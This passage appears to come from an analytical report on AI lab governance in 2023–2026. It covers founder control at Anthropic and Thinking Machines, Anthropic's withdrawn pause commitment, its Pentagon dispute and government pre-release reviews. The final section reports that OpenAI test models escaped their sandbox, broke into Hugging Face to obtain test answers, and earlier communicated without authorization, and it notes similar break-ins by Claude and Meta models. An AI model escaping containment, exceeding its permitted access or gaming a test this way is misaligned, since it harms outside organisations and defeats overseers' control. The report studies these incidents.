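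The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. If they don't, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace the whole board at once.

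Class F would not necessarily protect Amodei from a dismissal like Altman's. If all four of the trust's directors voted against him, they would win 4–3, and only the trust, not the founders, could remove them. One of those four seats was empty in October 2026. With that vacancy, the vote would tie 3–3 if the trust's remaining directors opposed him and the other three directors backed him.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's have a formal vote. That vote could protect a capable chief executive from a rash board, but it could also keep a bad one in place if employees fear their shares would lose value.

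None of these reports quotes Anthropic citing OpenAI's crisis as a reason. The filing, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions against their financial interests.

### Companies founded by people who were there

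Sutskever and Murati saw the crisis from inside OpenAI, and both later started companies. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, began in June 2024 as an ordinary for-profit business, without a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's. It has promised to sell nothing before it builds a safe superintelligence, but that promise is a business plan, which its managers could revise.

Murati had been interim chief executive for two days when the board replaced her. In 2025, while she was raising $2 billion for Thinking Machines, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that she would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the others' four, so she could win even if they all opposed her. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) adds that the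 founding team's shares would reportedly carry 100 times the usual votes.

Murati's arrangement differs from the usual kind of founder control. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can replace hostile directors, but those directors may act first, as OpenAI's did when they dismissed Altman without warning in November 2023. Murati's extra votes count in board meetings, so the directors could not dismiss her without her agreement. Someone who had watched Altman's dismissal would want that protection.

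Murati may also have obtained control over board votes simply because investors were desperate to fund her. Palazzolo reports in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that venture capitalists were competing hard for founders who had been executives at OpenAI or Anthropic. Lawyers called Murati's control unprecedented. One investor told Fortune that it defeated the purpose of having a board, and expected few other investors to accept such terms. Competition among investors can explain why Murati got what she asked for, but not why she asked for control over board votes in particular.

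### Did founders learn to keep control for themselves?

The table below sorts the changes by how they relate to the crisis. No company appears to have publicly attributed a change to it.

| Lab | Structure or change | Date | Relation to the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust that elects directors | 2021, revised by October 2023 | Earlier |
| Anthropic | Founders' 50.1% vote | Autumn 2026 | Later, no stated link |
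| xAI | Adopted public benefit status | 2023 | Earlier |
| xAI | Dropped public benefit status | May 2024 | Later, no stated link |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary for-profit company | June 2024 | Later, no stated link |
| Thinking Machines | Murati's majority on the board | 2025 | Later, no stated link |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Control by a parent company or founder | Before the crisis | Earlier |

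Google DeepMind was still an Alphabet subsidiary in autumn 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg still controlled Meta's shareholder votes. Neither lab had an independent board like OpenAI's to abolish, so their unchanged structures are weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI's crisis deterred rivals from independent oversight. They could also have changed their internal safety committees without outsiders noticing.

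Anthropic's founders are the most important case, because they run a frontier lab and gained a lot of formal power after the crisis. But the timing suggests that they were thinking mainly about the stock market. If Altman's dismissal had frightened them, they could have asked for special votes in 2024, but they waited almost three years, until just before public investors could start buying voting shares.

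Founder control was also common by then. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 US tech companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The share among all companies was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A tech company therefore had about an even chance of choosing such a structure, regardless of its view of OpenAI. Investors had little reason to object, since Ritter found that tech companies with several classes of stock had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class had trailed by 2.4 points.

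The founders also kept the trust, although a stock market listing gave them an obvious opportunity to abolish it. They let it go on choosing a majority of the board, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had concluded that independent directors were too dangerous. Anthropic seems to have done more to protect its mission from public shareholders than to protect its chief executive from the board.

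We therefore think the crisis probably influenced Murati's company, Thinking Machines, but find little sign that it changed how the established labs are structured. Even there, Murati's control of the board did not solve the problem that had defeated OpenAI's directors, which was that staff could leave. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that several key employees, including members of the founding team, left Thinking Machines in January 2026, and that some returned to OpenAI.

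## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

Anthropic's trust and share classes determine who runs the company, and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, limited what those people could do with a dangerous model. From September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Other labs had published similar frameworks after Anthropic's, so the withdrawal is a test of whether weaker commitments spread the same way.

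### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The idea came from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asked each developer to state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR thought such policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

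Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its best model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training one, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminals and terrorists. Before Anthropic released it, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic would pause if it was not ready to meet these requirements.

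The policy also contained a safety margin. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set off the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model crossed the alarm point just after one test, its effective compute could therefore grow almost fourfold before the next and still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

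Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. But it added in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat its own model as less dangerous just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

Anthropic relaxed several details of its policy over the next two years, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin as a fixed requirement. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) issued that month still contained the central commitment not to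 train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 measures to a wider range of uses. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

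The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) promised that these reports would discuss any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry.

Three commitments depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
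|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
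| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

None of these covers the situation people worry about most in a race, a careless competitor close behind. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is about 41%.

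The promises to delay also start late. In version 3.0, "highly capable" roughly meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model could be useful to someone making a biological weapon well before it reached that point, leaving Anthropic with only its own plans to follow. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the three commitments but redefines the threshold. It also includes a statement, first added in April, that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

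### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, explained the change to Shakeel Hashim for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He said the company had hoped its original commitments would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but they had not. If Anthropic stopped training while others continued, he did not think it would have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all". It would also lose access to the most advanced models, which it uses for safety research. Kaplan's argument applies to Anthropic stopping alone, which is why the company still promises to delay if it has a substantial lead.

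Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies and now works at Anthropic, argued instead that the old commitments pressured staff to understate what a model could do, with little benefit to safety. If they reported that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop work. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to motivate people, and compared them to trying to set a world record in a 5K instead of a personal best.

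Anthropic added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. Some later safeguards also appeared impossible for any one company to put in place alone. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

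Anthropic loosened its commitments in anticipation of careless rivals, and did not say that any rival had already forced it to. In the new policy, it described a world in which the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and said that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had addressed the same problem ten months earlier. On April 15, 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the full text of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can do so only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

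Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. It lets OpenAI weaken its own protections because a rival has a dangerous model, an excuse that Anthropic had rejected in its 2023 footnote. But OpenAI's conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has developed or released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise before any rival had done what it feared.

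Under a less noticed passage, rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the company's safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that competitors use. This passage does not include the conditions about confirming and announcing a change. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion in its title. If that conclusion is right, the clause about rivals loosened a policy that was already not very binding.

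Karnofsky has said he began pushing for Anthropic's change in February 2025, two months before OpenAI announced its clause, so the idea did not come from the clause. The clause may still have made the change easier to defend. Both companies had also faced the same obstacle since 2023, as neither could count on a government to hold its competitors to the same rules.

### Two labs that copy each other

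Suppose two labs each rate their safeguards from 0 to 100. Each lab would choose a standard of 80 if it were alone, and sets its safeguards halfway between that standard and the other lab's current level, so both stay at 80.

Lab A then lowers its own standard to 40. Its safeguards drop to 60, halfway between 40 and lab B's 80. Lab B still believes in a standard of 80, but it now moves to 70, halfway between 80 and 60. Lab A responds by going down to 55 and lab B to 67.5. If *a* and *b* are the two labs' safeguards, they settle where both of these are true:

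*a* = (40 + *b*)/2 and *b* = (80 + *a*)/2, which gives *a* ≈ 53 and *b* ≈ 67.

Lab A's initial cut of 20 points has led to a combined loss of 40 points, a third of it at a lab whose managers never changed their views on safety.

The same rule can also raise safeguards. If lab A commits to 90 whatever lab B does, and lets an outside evaluator confirm it, lab B rises to 85 and both labs end up safer than at the start. Verification matters most when trust is already low. If lab A is at 53 and lab B is at 67, and lab B can't check lab A's new promise, it may assume that nothing has changed and stay at 67, 18 points lower than if it could check.

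The real clauses work a little differently. OpenAI must stay above the rival it is responding to, so if lab A falls to 60, a lab B with OpenAI's clause must stay above 60. If lab A has the same clause, it cannot undercut lab B, and the decline stops. But if lab A has no clause, it can cut again to 40, and lab B may follow it down to 41. Anthropic's second commitment resembles the upward half of the example, since it requires Anthropic to match careful rivals. But it depends on evidence about their safeguards, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

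### Whether stopping alone would help

The case for Anthropic's decision is strongest when the danger is misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever lab has the weakest safeguards. Improving the safeguards at a lab that already has stronger ones therefore changes little. If that lab pauses, it gives up customers, staff and influence, and the terrorist can still get help from another lab.

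This argument is weaker for accidents, in which a lab loses control of its own model, because each lab adds its own risk. If two labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. If one lab pauses, the chance falls to 5%. The benefit disappears only if the pause roughly doubles the other lab's risk. That could happen if the other lab hired the paused lab's staff who wanted to keep building and sped up, but Anthropic gave no estimate.

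Critics also dispute Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments. They argue that a promise to stop is bound to put pressure on a company's assessments when a model approaches the threshold, because stopping is expensive, but that Anthropic could have given the decision to outsiders with no stake in the answer instead of dropping the requirement to stop. Karnofsky replies that few suitable reviewers exist, and that a company forced to choose between a ruinous pause and a generous reading of its own tests would eventually abandon the promise anyway, with more damage to everyone's trust in such policies.

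Hashim accepts that the company's reasoning makes sense on its own terms, but calls the word "cannot" in the new policy a word game, since Anthropic could pause and has chosen not to promise to. He sees the change as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. The defenders can agree with much of that. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the voluntary policy achieved something even though its strongest promise didn't last. We find the defence convincing for misuse but not for accidents. A narrower revision could have kept the promise to pause for models Anthropic might be unable to control.

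### Rivals' frameworks from February to August 2026

Anthropic says its 2023 safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. If rivals followed Anthropic as readily when it weakened its commitments, one might have replaced a firm promise with a conditional one by August 2026 and cited Anthropic as the reason.

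OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 93 days after Anthropic's change. The document explains how the company meets its obligations under California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. Its rules for assessing and reducing risk contain no exception for rivals' conduct and do not mention Anthropic. The deadlines and content of the law and the code explain the document better than anything Anthropic did, so it is an example of common cause.

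OpenAI (2026) said the same day that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 clause therefore seems to have stayed in force, at least until OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after the Hugging Face breach.

This is only weak evidence against contagion. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic had only changed a policy, so OpenAI could not have invoked the clause because of version 3.0 alone. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI might have responded differently, and testing that would require comparing their frameworks line by line from before and after February. A lab that loosened its framework would also have little reason to name Anthropic, because it could cite competition in general, as Anthropic had.

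That same week, Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, so any policy changes rivals made in the spring could have been a response to that dispute rather than to the dropped promise.

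## The US government penalises Anthropic, 2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Dario Amodei met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss two limits the company would not give up. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Three days later the government banned Anthropic's products. This crisis came from outside the lab and followed a refusal to loosen safeguards, so if it deterred rivals, it would make them less careful.

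### The dispute over two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts, is the most detailed public account of how the relationship broke down.

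Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it disagreed.

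On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

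Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the formal designation on March 3.

Officials kept some ties with Anthropic. On March 4 Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close". The Washington Post reported the same day that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran, according to Hendrix in *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*.

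### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts have disagreed at every stage.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Suspends the ban and the designation |
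| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the parallel designation |
| August 27 | California district court | Rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the parallel designation, 2–1 |

The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the military's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that operation.

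The 2018 law is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions. This reasoning could apply to any frontier lab, since all of them shape their models this way. In the case before Lin, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

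Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

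For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems. MeriTalk reported that Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. By September 11, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

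A rival would draw different lessons from the two rulings. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company high security clearances and praised its work. She thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly. If Lin is right, a lab might be able to keep similar limits by negotiating in private.

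The D.C. Circuit majority held instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On that reading, being discreet would not have protected the company, and a rival that wants the work has to accept the term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her argument that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

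### What rivals agreed to

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Earlier that week, according to Transformer, Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines but still hoped to negotiate a deal. OpenAI was therefore seeking the agreement before Anthropic lost its place, so the ban can have changed only the timing and perhaps the terms.

Amodei did not believe OpenAI had kept those red lines. In a memo to staff, which The Information published on March 4, he described the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He also accused them of telling "straight up lies" about it. He had an obvious interest in discrediting the company that had just replaced his own. Anthropic's own limits also depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, since the company could neither monitor nor enforce them.

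A safety layer is presumably software that blocks or flags certain requests. It could protect people better than a contractual promise, but only if the lab decided what the software blocked and the military could not have it removed.

The wording of the contract matters most when no law forbids a use. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, photographs and financial data on millions of Americans, and want an AI system to combine them into a profile of each person. If no law forbids this, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it. Anthropic's limit would have forbidden it as mass surveillance. A lab can therefore truthfully say that its contract rules out illegal surveillance, even if it has given up the protection that Anthropic was defending.

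According to Transformer, Musk's xAI agreed in the same week, before the ban, to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems. Google's position is less clear. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude. Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so all three labs have probably had to accept the "any lawful use" wording in their new agreements, unless he allowed an exception.

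The labs and the Pentagon have not made these terms easy to check. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Altman's claim to share Anthropic's red lines is a statement about OpenAI's intentions and does not establish what OpenAI signed.

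### Employees who supported a competitor

On March 13, four days after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to side with the company. They filed their brief in a personal capacity and submitted it again on April 22, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong.

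None of the frontier labs filed a brief in its own name in the D.C. case, but four technology trade associations did. Companies can object to a government's conduct through such groups without identifying themselves. The associations' main concern was commercial. In California, associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, criticised the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

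The employees who signed the court brief against the Pentagon risked annoying their employers, which wanted its business. The brief did not stop those employers from competing for Anthropic's work, and the Pentagon was testing both companies' models three months later.

### Deterrence or opportunism?

Hegseth's January rule, which imposed the Pentagon's terms on the whole industry, probably explains more of the rivals' contract terms than Anthropic's punishment does. That would make the rule a common cause of the punishment and the contract terms. He imposed it seven weeks before the ban, and xAI reached its agreement before the ban, which weakens the explanation that the ban frightened rivals into accepting the terms. Hegseth also told Amodei that other vendors had never objected. If so, they had no limits to abandon, though he was bargaining at the time and may have exaggerated.

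OpenAI's timing is consistent with opportunism. If OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, it could have held off signing until the dispute was resolved, and Michael's email of March 4 suggests that a compromise was still possible. Hegseth's bargaining power came largely from having other suppliers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them or go without the best American models. But OpenAI could not expect to achieve this alone, because xAI had already agreed to his terms. The employees' petition described this prisoner's dilemma a few months later.

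The journalist Kelsey Piper expected a different kind of deterrence. Transformer quotes her argument that Anthropic was vulnerable only because it had done the work needed to serve the government on classified projects, and that OpenAI, which had not, faced no threat. "Everyone else is taking notes," she wrote. That lesson would have kept rivals away from classified work, but OpenAI and xAI moved closer to the Pentagon that week.

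The ban could still deter labs from objecting in future, because the threatened penalty was much larger than the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In court it estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which means at least $2 billion. If a rival had the same amounts at stake, even a 5% chance of such a ban would mean an expected loss of at least $100 million, as much as the contract could pay in a year. Lin's ruling has removed most of this wider threat, but rivals cannot be sure that it will survive an appeal.

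Anthropic lost some business. In a lawsuit over the harm it had suffered, it gave evidence that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with fears about being associated with the company, and that one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had no reason to count the users and recruits its refusal attracted, so the filings are little help in judging whether it gained any.

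The government also continued to seek Anthropic's newest technology. Senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together on Claude Mythos, the model that had found long-unnoticed security flaws. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use it. A rival could reasonably conclude that a lab can survive a quarrel with the government if officials badly want its model, which would be a reason to speed up.

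### Restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The second episode of 2026 concerned releases and began with the same model, Mythos. Anthropic had shared a preview of it with about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Around the start of May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to share it with another 70, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

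On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them. During the summer, Washington intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to officials' fears about hacking.

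Only some of these steps had a clear legal form.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Ordered or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 1 | White House opposes wider access to Mythos | A stated objection |
| May 5 | Labs agree to government testing before release | Voluntary |
| June | Trump tells officials to create a review process | An order to officials |
| Summer | Interventions over Fable and Mythos, then GPT-5.6 | Unclear |
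| August 4 | Labs accept review of up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |

Axios calls the summer interventions "improvised regulation" and does not name a legal power behind either. The administration has decided not to publish the August framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs its contents from other reports and a source familiar with the White House briefing. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Under Trump's June order, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified.

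A voluntary request is harder to refuse when it comes from a government that has just blacklisted a company for saying no. No lab has said it agreed for this reason, and the labs had other reasons, including their own concern about hacking. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes the arrangement, told Nolan that it amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

### Whether rivals changed their release plans

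We could conclude that the restrictions on Anthropic made a rival more careful only if the rival held back a model before officials asked it to. GPT-5.6 is not an example of this. Officials had the same worry about OpenAI's model as about Anthropic's, so the government's response to AI hacking caused the restrictions on both companies.

The May agreements come closer to showing an effect on rivals. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the Commerce Department announced them one day after reports that the White House was considering requiring approval of new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have accepted voluntary testing to avoid something stricter, but they must have begun negotiating before those reports appeared. The April 7 disclosure about Mythos is a more likely trigger, and it was about AI capabilities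 rather than the penalties against Anthropic.

The August framework asks labs to submit models when they are nearly ready to launch. A lab that releases a model every 60 days could submit each one 30 days before launch and keep the same pace, though its customers would receive each model up to a month later. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the developer of such a model were 90 days behind a closed lab that waited the full 30 days, the gap between their releases would shrink to 60 days.

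The framework also reportedly limits the lab's own employees' access to the model during the review. Labs use their best models to write code and do research, so a month without one could slow work on the next. This gives them a reason to argue that a model falls outside the framework, or to say less about what it can do. After Anthropic's detailed disclosure in April, the White House objected to wider access, which is unlikely to encourage other labs to be open. Testing before release makes it harder to hide what a model can do, but only if the lab submits the model.

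The heads of the three leading labs responded to the restrictions by asking for more regulation. Within five weeks that summer, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published proposals for outside testing of frontier models. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

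These proposals could protect both the public and the companies' own positions. A lab that already faces restrictions loses less if its competitors face them too, and large labs have lawyers and security staff to handle certification, while start-ups often don't. Amodei asked for the strongest federal power of the three. Although his company was suing the government, he wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

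## The Hugging Face breach and the training pauses, July to October 2026

The crises described so far concerned directors, staff, contracts and written promises. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, and the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's rivals ran similar tests, so their engineers had something specific to check, and outsiders can date much of what the rivals did next.

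### The breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. The company did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

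OpenAI had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it had relaxed the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

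OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, also concluded that the models were chasing a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. OpenAI shut down the prototype after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

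OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. According to US Representative Casar (2026), the company admitted in its August 26 technical report that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorization in late May. Nobody had escalated it as a serious problem.

### Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta

Over the next six weeks, the labs' disclosures and pauses came so close together that their order matters.

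| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review its cybersecurity tests and stops running them |
| July 28 | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses break-ins by Claude models at three organizations |
| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own test |
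| August 5 | Meta discloses a break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model |
| August 7 | OpenAI says its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities |
| August 14 | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses that it has paused some training too |

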